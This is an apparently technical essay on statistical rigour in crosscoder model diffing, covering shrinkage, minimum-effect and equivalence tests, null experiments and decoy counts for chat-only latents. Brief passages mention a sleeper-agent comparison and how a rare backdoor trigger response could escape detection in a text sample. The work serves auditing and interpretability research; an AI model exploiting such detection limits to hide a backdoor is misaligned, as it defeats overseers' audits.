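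Biologists meet the same problem in large experiments. Love, Huber and Anders (2014) point out in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* that genes regulate one another through dense networks, so a treatment that has any effect probably affects most genes a little. The hypothesis of exactly no effect is then wrong for many genes, and the number of significant genes depends as much on the size of the experiment as on the biology. The worked example in *From reads to genes to pathways* compared cells from pregnant and lactating mice and found more than 5,000 significant genes.

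### The same ratio from 20 tokens and from 200,000

Ranking by the size of the difference has the opposite weakness, because ratios are noisy when there is little data. Ordinary counting noise could easily make a gene's activity seem to double from 4 counts in one sample to 8 in another, but almost certainly not from 400 to 800. In data on two strains of mice, Love and colleagues found that the weakly expressed genes seemed to differ most, only because their ratios were the noisiest.

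The Latent Scaling ratio behaves in the same way. Let $P_k$ and $Q_k$ again be the base and chat terms that document $k$ contributes, so that $\hat\nu = \sum_k P_k / \sum_k Q_k$. A standard approximation for its standard error is

$$s \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k (P_k - \hat\nu\,Q_k)^2}}{\sum_k Q_k}$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the latent is active on one token per document, always with activation 1. The chat activations contain 1.0 of its direction on average and the base activations contain 0.15. Overlapping features make both amounts vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, mostly in step (correlation 0.8). The quantity $P_k - 0.15\,Q_k$ then has a standard deviation of 0.44, and the standard error is 0.44 divided by the square root of the number of tokens:

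| Active tokens | Estimated ν | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| 200,000 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.148 to 0.152 |

The two latents would look identical in a list of ratios. The second latent's ratio is known almost exactly, but the first latent could be absent from the base model or present there at more than a third of its chat strength.

Sorting by ratio makes this worse, because the noisiest latents tend to land at the top of the list. Among 1,000 latents with a true ratio of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.1, about 160 will show a ratio below 0.2 by chance, but none would if the standard error were 0.001. Some estimates are even negative. Minder and colleagues removed latents with a negative base scaling factor from their original-type crosscoder, 46 in the reconstruction and one in the error. These latents typically had low maximum activations,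 and the researchers suspect that complicated interactions between latents caused the negative values.

### Pulling uncertain differences towards zero

Effect-size shrinkage deals with this by moving each estimated difference towards zero, and moving it further the less certain it is. Write $\delta = 1 - \nu$ for the share of a latent's chat strength that the base model lacks, so that a shared latent has $\delta = 0$. Suppose that across the whole dictionary the true values of $\delta$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, called the prior. If a latent has an estimate $\hat\delta$ with standard error $s$, the best guess at its true value is

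$$\tilde\delta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\;\hat\delta$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, three latents that all have an estimated ratio of 0.15 end up far apart:

| Active tokens | Standard error | Fraction of the difference kept | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 200,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The correction is reasonable because latents with moderate differences are much more common than latents with extreme ones. An estimate of 0.15 from five tokens is therefore more likely to come from a latent with a moderate difference whose sample happened to be extreme than from a latent with an extreme difference. Shrinkage biases each uncertain estimate but reduces the average squared error over all of them.

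The researcher can estimate $\tau$ from the data. The estimates vary across latents both because the true values differ and because of noise, so their variance is roughly $\tau^2$ plus the average of $s^2$. If the estimates have a variance of 0.05 and the average $s^2$ is 0.01, then $\tau^2$ is about 0.04. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. The prior should come from the whole dictionary, because under a prior fitted only to latents already labelled chat-only, large differences would be typical and would barely shrink.

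DESeq2, a program by Love and colleagues, applies the idea twice. Many experiments have only two or three samples per group, too few to measure how much a gene varies within a group. DESeq2 therefore fits a curve relating variability to activity level across all genes, and moves each gene's variability estimate towards the curve unless it lies far above it. It then estimates every gene's difference between groups on the usual logarithmic scale, fits a zero-centred normal distribution to those estimates, and re-estimates the differences with this distribution as the prior. Sharing information about variability across latents would also help in model diffing if someone tuned the same base model five times, since five ratios per latent give a poor estimate of their spread.

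Love and colleagues tested the second step by replication. They split the mice into two halves, each containing both strains, and listed the 100 genes with the largest differences in each half. The two lists shared only 21 genes when they used ordinary estimates, but 81 when they used shrunken ones. The test doesn't require knowing which latents are really chat-specific, so researchers could run it on a crosscoder by computing the ratios on two separate sets of documents.

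Most earlier methods shrank only the difference or only the variance. Bar, Booth and colleagues (2010), in *Laplace Approximated EM Microarray Analysis*, sort methods by whether they shrink one or both. They note that the popular limma program models both but shrinks every gene's difference by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Their model also estimates the centre of the differences instead of fixing it at zero, since there is no reason to expect an average difference of zero between, say, two species. Likewise, the typical latent in Gemma may not sit exactly at a ratio of 1, because the chat model has somewhat larger activations than its base model.

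### When most latents are shared and a few are not

A normal prior is a poor fit for chat-tuning. Suppose nearly all latents are almost equally strong in both models, so the fitted $\tau$ is 0.05. A latent that is truly absent from the base model might have an estimated difference of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1. The formula keeps only a fifth of this difference and gives a ratio of 0.8, so the most important latent in the dictionary would look mostly shared. A normal prior can also shrink too little. *aFold*, a paper on a competing method, notes that when many genes differ, the normal distribution that DESeq2 fits becomes so wide that it hardly shrinks anything.

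Later methods use priors with heavier tails, under which large differences are rare but not absurd. *Fast effect size shrinkage software for beta-binomial models of allelic imbalance* describes the aim of such methods, which is to shrink estimates that are large only because they are noisy and to leave real changes alone. The program apeglm does this with a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution near its centre but falls off much more slowly. With both priors set to a width of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.1, the results are:

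| Estimated difference | After shrinkage, normal prior | After shrinkage, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Both priors remove the small difference, but only the Cauchy prior keeps the large one.

### Adaptive shrinkage and the sign of a difference

A more flexible method estimates the shape of the prior as well as its width. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, assumes only that the distribution of true differences has a single peak at zero, so that small differences are more common than large ones. His adaptive shrinkage builds the prior from a spike at exactly zero plus many zero-centred normal distributions of fixed widths, from very narrow to very wide. It finds the weights that best fit the estimates, given their standard errors, with a slight preference for the spike. The method then gives a probability distribution for each latent's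 true difference.

The probability that this distribution gives to a difference of exactly zero depends heavily on how large a spike at zero the method assumes, because the data can't distinguish a difference of zero from one of 0.0001. Stephens quotes the statistician John Tukey, who thought two effects were "always different—in some decimal place" and suggested asking whether the evidence is strong enough to tell the sign of the difference.

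The local false sign rate is the probability that the best guess of an effect's sign is wrong. In Stephens's example, an effect is negative with probability 0.95, zero with probability 0.03 and positive with probability 0.02. The best guess is "negative", which is wrong with probability 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. This rate is more robust to the assumed spike at zero than the probability that the true effect is zero. If the observation is exactly zero, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the spike. With a symmetric prior, the false sign rate is at least one half whatever the spike, which is correct because the observation contains no information about the sign.

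Keeping the estimate and the standard error separate also stops noisy measurements from weakening the results for precise ones. Stephens simulated a dataset in which half the measurements had a standard error of 1 and half had a standard error of 10. Standard methods, which use only a single number per test, such as a p-value, became less confident about the precise half when he added the noisy half. Adaptive shrinkage gave the same results for the precise half either way. A crosscoder dictionary also mixes precise and noisy measurements, because some latents are active on many thousands of tokens and others on a handful.

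The method's assumptions need checking before anyone applies it to latents. The clearest worry is the assumption that the distribution of effects has a single peak, since Lindsey and colleagues saw three separate groups in their plot of relative lengths. However, Minder and colleagues attribute that clean separation to the sparsity penalty, and a later benchmark, *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, found only slightly too many false discoveries when the true effects had more than one peak. Asymmetry may matter more. Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones, and in Stephens's simulations with lopsided effects, nominal 95% bounds from symmetric priors held only 84–86% of the time for the significant effects. Bounds from an asymmetric version held 92% of the time. The basic method also assumes that an effect's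 size is unrelated to its standard error, but model-specific latents tend to be active more often than shared ones and so have smaller standard errors. Fitting separate priors for frequent and rare latents would be a simple precaution.

Being sure of the sign of the difference also doesn't show that a latent is chat-specific. Under the normal prior of width 0.2, the latent with 20 active tokens and an estimated ratio of 0.15 is almost certainly stronger in the chat model, but the probability that its true ratio is below 0.2 is only about 9%.

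### Why the sparsity penalty does the opposite

The L1 penalty in the original type of crosscoder also shrinks estimates towards zero, but it shrinks the strength in each model instead of the difference between them. The concept in the earlier shrinkage example had strengths of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With a smaller penalty of 0.2 per unit of length, the fitted lengths are 0.8 and 0.1, so the absolute difference stays at 0.7 while the base length falls from 30% of the chat length to 12.5%.

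A penalty of the same size on the difference, $0.2\,|C - B|$, would give lengths of 0.8 and 0.5:

| | Chat length | Base length | Relative norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Penalty on each length | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Penalty on the difference | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Penalising each length turns an unlabelled latent into a chat-only one. Penalising the difference instead could hide real changes, but that error does not add false entries to the list. Gerard and Stephens describe two genomics methods that place a sparsity penalty on the difference between conditions. They prefer empirical Bayes because it provides intervals and error rates as well as estimates.

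With more data, effect-size shrinkage fades and the estimates approach the unshrunken ones, but the sparsity penalty does not fade.

### Testing for a difference of at least a given size

Shrinkage gives better estimates, but an auditor may still want a test. The simplest way to exclude trivial differences is to keep only genes whose change is both statistically significant and above some minimum size. *edgeR v4*, which describes another widely used program, warns that filters of this kind favour weakly expressed genes and can let through more false discoveries than intended. The p-value only shows that the difference isn't zero, so a noisy gene can pass that test and then exceed the minimum by luck.

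A minimum-effect test builds the minimum into the hypothesis. In the TREAT method, the null hypothesis is that the true difference lies anywhere between $-e$ and $e$. For an estimate $x$ with standard error $s$, *Topconfects* gives the p-value as

$$p(e) = \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| - e}{s}\right)\right] + \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| + e}{s}\right)\right]$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution. With $e = 0$, this is the ordinary two-sided test. For larger $e$, the first term measures how far the estimate lies beyond the minimum, and the second is usually negligible. *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold* explains why the result is cautious: out of all the values the null hypothesis allows, TREAT uses the one that is hardest to reject.

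For the latent with 20 active tokens, $x$ is 0.85 and $s$ is 0.10. Testing whether the base model lacks at least half of the chat strength ($e = 0.5$) gives a p-value of about 0.001. Testing whether it lacks at least 80% ($e = 0.8$) gives 0.31. So 20 tokens are enough to show that the latent is much weaker in the base model, but not that its ratio is below 0.2. With 200,000 tokens, the estimate is 50 standard errors above 0.8.

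DESeq2 offers a similar test on its shrunken estimates, in which a gene must exceed the minimum by a margin that grows with the uncertainty of its estimate. *Topconfects* instead finds the largest minimum that each gene would still pass and ranks the genes by that value. In its example, an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 1 and 10 degrees of freedom has a 95% lower bound of about 3.2. In a ranking of latents by such bounds, a rare latent could reach the top only if its difference was large enough to make up for its uncertainty.

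### Why a failed search does not show absence

To call a feature chat-specific, a researcher has to show that it is missing from the base model, and ordinary significance tests are badly suited to this. If a latent counts as absent whenever its ratio is not significantly above 0, then a latent with a small positive ratio is more likely to count as absent when there is less data. For example, two latents can both have an estimated ratio of 0.15, one measured on 20 active tokens and the other on 200,000. The first estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 0, so that latent counts as absent. The second is about 150 standard errors above 0, so that latent counts as present, even though the evidence that its ratio is small is far better.

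An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the base model does contain a meaningful amount of the feature, and the researcher has to reject it. The first step is to decide what counts as meaningful, because no finite sample can show that a ratio is exactly 0. A limit of 0.2 would match the usual cut-off of 0.9 on the relative norm difference, which allows the base direction one fifth of the chat length. The test then compares an upper confidence bound with the limit:

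$$\hat\nu + t\,s < 0.2$$

For a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, $t$ is about 1.64 for large samples and 1.73 for 20 tokens. The bound is 0.32 for the latent with 20 tokens and 0.152 for the one with 200,000, so only the second passes.

The researcher can run this test without dividing by a noisy number. If the chat total is positive, the ratio is below 0.2 exactly when the average of $P_k - 0.2\,Q_k$ is negative, so the researcher can compute this quantity for each document and use an ordinary one-sided test on its average.

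A ratio of 0.2 is $\delta = 0.8$ away from the shared value of 1, so this is almost the same calculation as the minimum-effect test with $e = 0.8$. For genes, the two calculations are quite different because "no change" is the only natural reference point. A latent's ratio has two reference points, 1 for shared and 0 for absent, so showing that it is far below 1 also shows that it is close to 0.

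Love and colleagues include an equivalence test in DESeq2 for genes that a treatment barely affects. They describe it as looking for evidence that an effect is weak, since it is rarely possible to get evidence that the effect is zero. A gene with very few counts fails the test even if its estimated effect is exactly zero. The same would happen with latents that are active on few tokens. In the earlier set-up, an estimate of 0 has an upper bound of 0.19 with 20 active tokens and 0.29 with 10.

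DESeq2 also requires users to switch off effect-size shrinkage for this test. Shrinkage uses a prior that differences are probably small, so using it to show that a difference is small would be circular. For latents, a prior centred on "shared" is safe because it pulls estimates away from the conclusion that a feature is absent. The L1 penalty amounts to a prior centred on "no base direction", which makes the argument for absence circular. A base direction of length zero in an L1 crosscoder is therefore poor evidence of absence, even before checking for artefacts.

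An equivalence version of Minder and colleagues' stricter test would require the upper bounds, not just the estimates, to be below 0.2 for the error ratio and 0.5 for the reconstruction ratio. The latent for questions about the model's own feelings has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, so it would pass only if the standard error of that ratio was below about 0.04.

### Detection limits

A negative result is easier to interpret if it comes with a detection limit, the smallest amount that the method would reliably have found. Suppose a researcher reports a base direction whenever the ratio is significantly above 0 in a one-sided 5% test. The true ratio must then be about 3.3 standard errors above 0 to be detected 95% of the time. In the earlier set-up, this limit is roughly 0.4 with 20 active tokens and 0.004 with 200,000. Finding no base direction is therefore very weak evidence of absence with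 20 tokens, but fairly strong evidence with 200,000.

This calculation includes only the noise from sampling text. Overlapping features and imperfect reconstruction can also shift a ratio, and more text does not remove those shifts. Minder and colleagues list 15 interpretable latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder, and 13 have negative error ratios. Most are close to zero, but the one for stereotypes is −0.10. The base model can't contain a negative share of a concept, so something else must have moved that ratio by about 0.1. Unless researchers can identify and correct such shifts, a claimed detection limit of 0.004 for the error ratio would be optimistic, however many tokens they use.

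The text sample also limits what the researcher can rule out. Suppose the base model doesn't use the direction in any of 50,000 independent documents. If it used the direction in a share $p$ of all such documents, the probability of seeing no example would be $(1-p)^{50{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3 divided by 50,000. The researcher can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any use more common than about 6 documents in 100,000. A response to a rare backdoor trigger could easily be less common than that. The bound also applies only to the kind of text in the sample and to that particular direction, so it doesn't rule out a rotated copy of the feature.

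### How much the counts depend on the cut-off

The choice of limit can matter more than any of the statistics around it. Minder and colleagues counted the latents whose ratios fell below four different cut-offs. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Cut-off | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder | BatchTopK count ÷ L1 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 | 23 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 | 2.1 |
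| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 | 1.1 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the L1 count by more than 200 and the BatchTopK count by about 11. BatchTopK finds more latents at every cut-off, but its advantage shrinks from 23-fold to 10%. The lower cut-offs are more relevant to whether a feature is new, since a latent with a ratio of 0.79 has most of its chat strength in the base model.

The other model pairs show the same sensitivity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the L1 count rises from 234 to 2,440. For the medical model, the BatchTopK count rises from 13 to 529, so the same experiment could support a claim that medical training created a handful of features or several hundred. The set of candidates also affects the totals. The main Gemma comparison took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, but the BatchTopK count at 0.8 exceeds that, so these counts must come from a wider set.

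Minder and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for their patching experiments but no standard errors for the ratios. With 50 million tokens, sampling noise is probably small for latents that are often active. It could still matter for rare ones, especially at strict cut-offs, where many more latents lie just above the cut-off than below it. Gemma's L1 crosscoder has 13 latents below 0.2 and another 188 between 0.2 and 0.4. If 20 of those 188 had a true ratio of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.1, about three would fall below 0.2 by chance, a large error in a count of 13. The risk is greater for Llama 3.1 8B, because the researchers had limited computing power and used only 10 million tokens to estimate its ratios. For similar latents and text, a fifth of the data makes the standard errors about 2.2 times as large.

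Counting only latents whose upper confidence bound lies below the cut-off would exclude most of these chance entries, but would also leave out rare latents that really are specific. A researcher who wants the total number instead of a list could use adaptive shrinkage to estimate the distribution of true ratios, then read off the share below 0.2, 0.4 or any other cut-off.

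## What the method reports when nothing has changed

A null experiment measures how long a chat-only list would be if chat-tuning had created nothing, which standard errors and cut-offs don't show. The researcher runs the whole procedure on a comparison where the claimed kind of difference is missing and counts the entries it reports, all of which must be false. If the Gemma crosscoder with 134 chat-only latents also reported 120 on such a comparison, the list would be nearly worthless. With only two, most of the 134 would need an explanation other than the method itself.

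"Nothing has changed" can mean several things, and each version exposes different errors:

| Null experiment | What still varies | False findings it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of one model | Nothing in the activations | Programming errors, and designs that force latents to be exclusive |
| Two dictionaries for one model, trained with different seeds | The dictionary's starting point | Mismatches between separate dictionaries that a researcher might blame on tuning |
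| Base and chat activations swapped at random, document by document | Which documents count towards which model | Differences that rest on a few documents |
| The base model and a copy trained further on ordinary web text | Small changes throughout the weights | Entries that any further training would produce |
| Two chat models tuned with the same recipe | The order of examples and other accidents of tuning | Features that belong to one run and not to the recipe |

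Further training on web text is probably the most useful of these for testing the usual claim, that chat-tuning created a feature. It slightly changes the strength of many concepts, which is when Complete Shrinkage occurs. The extra training should move the activations about as far as chat-tuning did, since a smaller shift would give the method fewer chances to go wrong. The model still learns something from web text, so a few entries might reflect real changes, but chat-tuning could not have caused them.

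In the medical and reasoning models that Minder and colleagues studied, almost all of the exclusive labels produced with a sparsity penalty were false. This gives a hint of what to expect when nothing has changed, although the models' training was narrow and not neutral.

### Two identical copies of Llama

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to pick up small differences, so it might also report differences that don't exist. To check, they applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with no narrow fine-tuning. Their score is the length of one direction divided by the sum of both lengths, so equal lengths give 0.5, as they do on the relative norm difference. All the non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, which means that no direction was more than about 3% longer than its counterpart. None stood apart from the rest, and none passed the steering and activation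 checks that the researchers used elsewhere. They conclude that the method does not report false differences when the models are identical.

The result is correct, but the test could hardly have come out any other way. Two identical models produce the same activation $h$ for the same text, so the reconstruction error is

$$\|h - D^{A} f\|^2 + \|h - D^{B} f\|^2$$

where $f$ is the list of latent activations and $D^A$ and $D^B$ are the two decoders. Both decoders face the same least-squares problem, so the same solution is best for both. Delta-Crosscoder's extra term pushes them together as well, because the difference it has to reconstruct is zero. If the decoders also start with the same weights, as in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, every training step changes them by the same amount and every score stays at exactly 0.5. The small spread that Kassem and colleagues saw may come from different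 starting weights, or from the unpaired activations that they mix into the training data.

The original type of crosscoder would do just as well on this test. If a concept has a strength of 1.0 in both identical copies, a penalty of 0.35 leaves both decoder lengths at 0.65 and the score at 0.5, so Complete Shrinkage can't show up. Latent Decoupling could still appear if the decoders started from different weights, because twin latents have the same loss as one shared latent. With the same starting weights, the original crosscoder would pass perfectly, even though it got two thirds of its chat-only labels wrong on Gemma.

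The test can still catch some mistakes. If a programming error shifted one model's activations by a token, the two copies would no longer look identical. Crosscoders that reserve latents for one model would also fail the test, because those latents are exclusive by design. Delta-Crosscoder sets aside 80% of its dictionary for non-shared latents but doesn't constrain their lengths, and the test shows that setting them aside isn't enough to make them exclusive.

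Chance can, however, produce scores higher than 0.506. Almost any two models with different weights would exceed it, including a base model and a copy trained a little longer on web text. Comparing a model with itself is as easy a test as comparing a file of gene measurements with a copy of that file. Squair and colleagues set a harder test by splitting untreated animals into two groups, because the animals differed from one another.

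### Swapping the models' activations

*Measured or Real?* (2026) checks a method for comparing language models on benchmarks by randomly swapping scores between the models on each test question. Swapping keeps the real scores but removes their link to the models, so no model is better than any other and any difference the method reports is false. In 200 repeats on each of four benchmarks, the method reported at least one false difference 5% to 7% of the time, consistent with its intended rate of 5%.

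Randomly swapping the base and chat activations in half of the documents would not give a clean null if the swap came before training the crosscoder. The swap is done on whole documents because tokens within a document are correlated. Suppose chat-tuning created a feature. After the swap, the feature appears on side A in about half of the documents that contain it and on side B in the rest. The encoder receives both sides and can detect which one has the feature, so the best dictionary has one latent exclusive to A and another exclusive to B. The researcher would count both as false positives, although they come from a real change.

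Swapping after training avoids this. The researcher keeps the dictionary fixed, swaps each document's base term $P_k$ and chat term $Q_k$ with probability one half, recomputes the Latent Scaling ratio, and repeats this many times. Suppose a latent is active in only five documents and is stronger in the chat model in all of them. Of the 32 possible combinations of swaps, only the one that leaves all five documents unchanged gives a ratio as low as the original. The p-value therefore can't be below 1/32, or about 3%, however low the original ratio is.

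The swap is less useful for latents that are active in thousands of documents. It tests whether the two models are interchangeable, and with enough text nearly every latent will fail that test because of a trivial difference between the models. The swap also can't reveal errors in training, because it is done after training has finished.

### Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing the fish photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a deeper form of the same problem. It collects cases in which common methods, including sparse autoencoders,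 gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much more accurately than chance. However, no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. Random layers preserve much of the information in the input words, so a probe can find it even when the network has learned nothing.

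To turn this into a test, let $T$ be the result for the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the results for $B$ null networks. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Random weights would be a poor null for model diffing, because a random network differs from a chat model in almost everything, while the claim being tested is about the much smaller change from base to chat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that different nulls test different hypotheses, and lists partially trained checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) among the alternatives. Where a developer has published checkpoints from late in pretraining, comparing one of them with the finished base model would require less compute than further training on web text and could serve the same purpose.

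### When the data cannot decide

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow and how they measure error, and then report their uncertainty. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error. According to the paper, the most common tasks in the field are not identifiable, even with more data.

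The smallest example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output could be explained by A alone, by B alone, or by both. All three explanations predict the output correctly for both inputs, but an intervention can distinguish between them. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, whereas the explanation based on B alone predicts 0.

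Latent Decoupling has the same structure. The sparsity penalty is equal for a shared latent and a pair of twins, so no amount of text can favour one over the other. BatchTopK breaks the tie sensibly by favouring fewer active latents, but this choice is an assumption of the method and adds no evidence about the models.

*Null importance* (2026) makes a related distinction between what a zero result shows and what it is supposed to show. Under the sparsity penalty, a base direction of length zero shows only that a nonzero direction would have increased the penalty more than it reduced the error. It does not establish that the base model lacks the feature, which is how the zero is supposed to be read.

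*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the possible objection that better methods will solve these problems without new statistics, arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. A list of chat-only features needs no null experiment if a researcher uses it only to decide where to look next, but it does if an auditor cites it as evidence of what training added. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the use of interpretability as audit evidence. It varies seven choices in the analysis of circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, and concludes that the evidence does not hold up under reasonable changes to those choices.

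### Dictionaries against random baselines

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, a language model could describe the latents from the random networks about as accurately as those from the trained ones. But the latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

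A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers, who accepted the results but thought the automatic labelling partly explained them. This seems reasonable, because a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In their most successful baseline, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for finding concepts with a probe, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers.

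The near-random dictionaries had probably learned a good deal, since the constraint left their directions room to align partly with real features. A direction made of 0.8 of its random start and 0.6 of something perpendicular satisfies the constraint and can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. A purely random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Freezing the directions completely reduced the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the score for targeted changes from about 0.73 to 0.6 in another.

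Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders, and they say their figures may not carry over to them. Their results still weaken the common argument that a chat-only latent must be real because it has a clear meaning. Latents can score well on interpretability even when training has had little influence on their directions.

A random baseline can also be too hard to beat. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a test of whether directions lie in a subspace linked to moral concepts, using as its null random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. In a Qwen chat model, 5% of these random directions scored above 0.92, so a real direction had almost no room to score higher. In OLMo-3, the corresponding value was 0.26. The identical-copies test has the opposite problem, because its null scores are so close together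 that nearly any real comparison would stand out.

### Estimating the null from the latents themselves

The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a method that needs no separate experiment. If a treatment does not affect most genes, the middle of the distribution of their scores shows how unaffected genes behave in practice, including any distortions that the theory leaves out. The biologist fits a normal curve to this middle and judges the remaining genes against the curve's centre and width. Efron called the fitted curve the empirical null.

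This can reverse the conclusion about a latent. In an earlier example, a latent with a Latent Scaling ratio of 0.98 was 20 standard errors below 1. Suppose the bulk of the dictionary's ratios centre on 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.04. That latent is then less than one standard deviation from the centre and looks ordinary. A latent with a ratio of 0.15 is 20 standard deviations away and still stands out.

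The method defines "no difference" as whatever most latents do, so it would miss any effect of chat-tuning that applied to the whole dictionary. It is also little help with errors that occur only in the tails. In Gemma's original-type crosscoder, the chat-only latents form a separate group far from the shared ones. An empirical null fitted to the shared latents would flag all 3,176 chat-only latents as outliers, including the 2,132 with false labels.

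### Base-only latents as decoys

Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, have a way to estimate errors in the tail of a score distribution. A mass spectrometer breaks proteins into fragments and measures them, and a program matches each measurement to the most similar sequence in a database. To estimate how many matches are wrong, researchers expand the database with decoys, which are reversed or shuffled sequences that should not occur in the sample. A wrong match is about as likely to involve a decoy as a real sequence. If 1,000 matches to real sequences and 30 matches to decoys pass a threshold, then about 30 of the 1,000 are probably wrong.

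Base-only latents could play the part of decoys. Suppose that chat-tuning removes no features, so every base-only latent is an artefact, and that artefacts are equally common on both sides. The number of base-only latents then estimates the number of false chat-only ones. The smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B has 265 chat-only latents and, by Minder and colleagues' count, 98 base-only ones. The estimated false share is

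$$\frac{98}{265} \approx 37\%$$

This is an illustration of the method and not a published estimate. Minder and colleagues' own crosscoders allow a rough check, because Latent Scaling gives a separate count of their false labels:

| Crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B | Base-only | Chat-only | False share, from decoys | False share, from ν above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 1,437 | 3,176 | 45% | 67% |
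| BatchTopK | 5 | 134 | 4% | 0.7% |

With the sparsity penalty, the decoy estimate is too low. Even if all 1,437 base-only latents were artefacts, the chat side would have to contain about 1.5 times as many to account for the 2,132 false labels. With BatchTopK, the decoy estimate is too high, but a count of five is too small to conclude much from.

The chat model's larger activations could explain the imbalance under the penalty. Suppose both models use a concept in the same way, but activations are 20% larger in the chat model, so the concept's strength is 0.35 in the base model and 0.42 in the chat model. A penalty that removes 0.35 from each leaves 0 and 0.07, which makes the latent chat-only. If all concepts are scaled up like this, Complete Shrinkage always erases the base direction first and never produces a base-only latent. Latent Decoupling splits a concept into one latent for each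 model, so base-only latents are reasonable decoys for it but poor ones for Complete Shrinkage.

### Why both models had equally many exclusive latents

The decoy calculation assumes that every base-only latent is an artefact, which is probably false in Anthropic's comparisons. The two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, so the calculation would put the false share at nearly 100%. But the counts were also nearly equal between a helpful assistant and a sleeper agent, where most of the interpretable exclusive latents matched the sleeper agent's training, so at least some of the exclusive latents must reflect real differences.

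Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of the symmetry. In synthetic data, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so the training objective does not force the two sides to be equal. The open crosscoder's counts, 265 and 98, aren't symmetric either. The researchers therefore suspect that the cause is particular to their own models or training data. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the two sides just as even.

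Another synthetic experiment did reproduce the symmetry. The researchers let both models draw on the same pool of features but varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. The method reported features that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive latents, in equal numbers on the two sides. If real models behave like this, many exclusive latents are relocated features, each of which adds one entry to each list. The base-only count would then be a good estimate of how many chat-only latents represent something that the base model also has.

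If this explanation is right, base-only latents should have chat-only partners that point in nearly the same direction. In the original type of crosscoder trained on Gemma, the 109 nearly parallel pairs can cover at most 8% of the 1,437 base-only latents. Few of those latents can therefore be features that moved into matching pairs, although the crosscoder may have spread some relocated features over several latents. Gemma's lists were not symmetric, so the explanation could still be right for Anthropic's models.

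Chat-tuning may also suppress features, such as those for web-text habits that don't belong in dialogue. Each latent that is genuinely base-only makes the decoy estimate too high. If 30 of the open crosscoder's 98 base-only latents were genuine, the estimate would fall from 37% to 26%.

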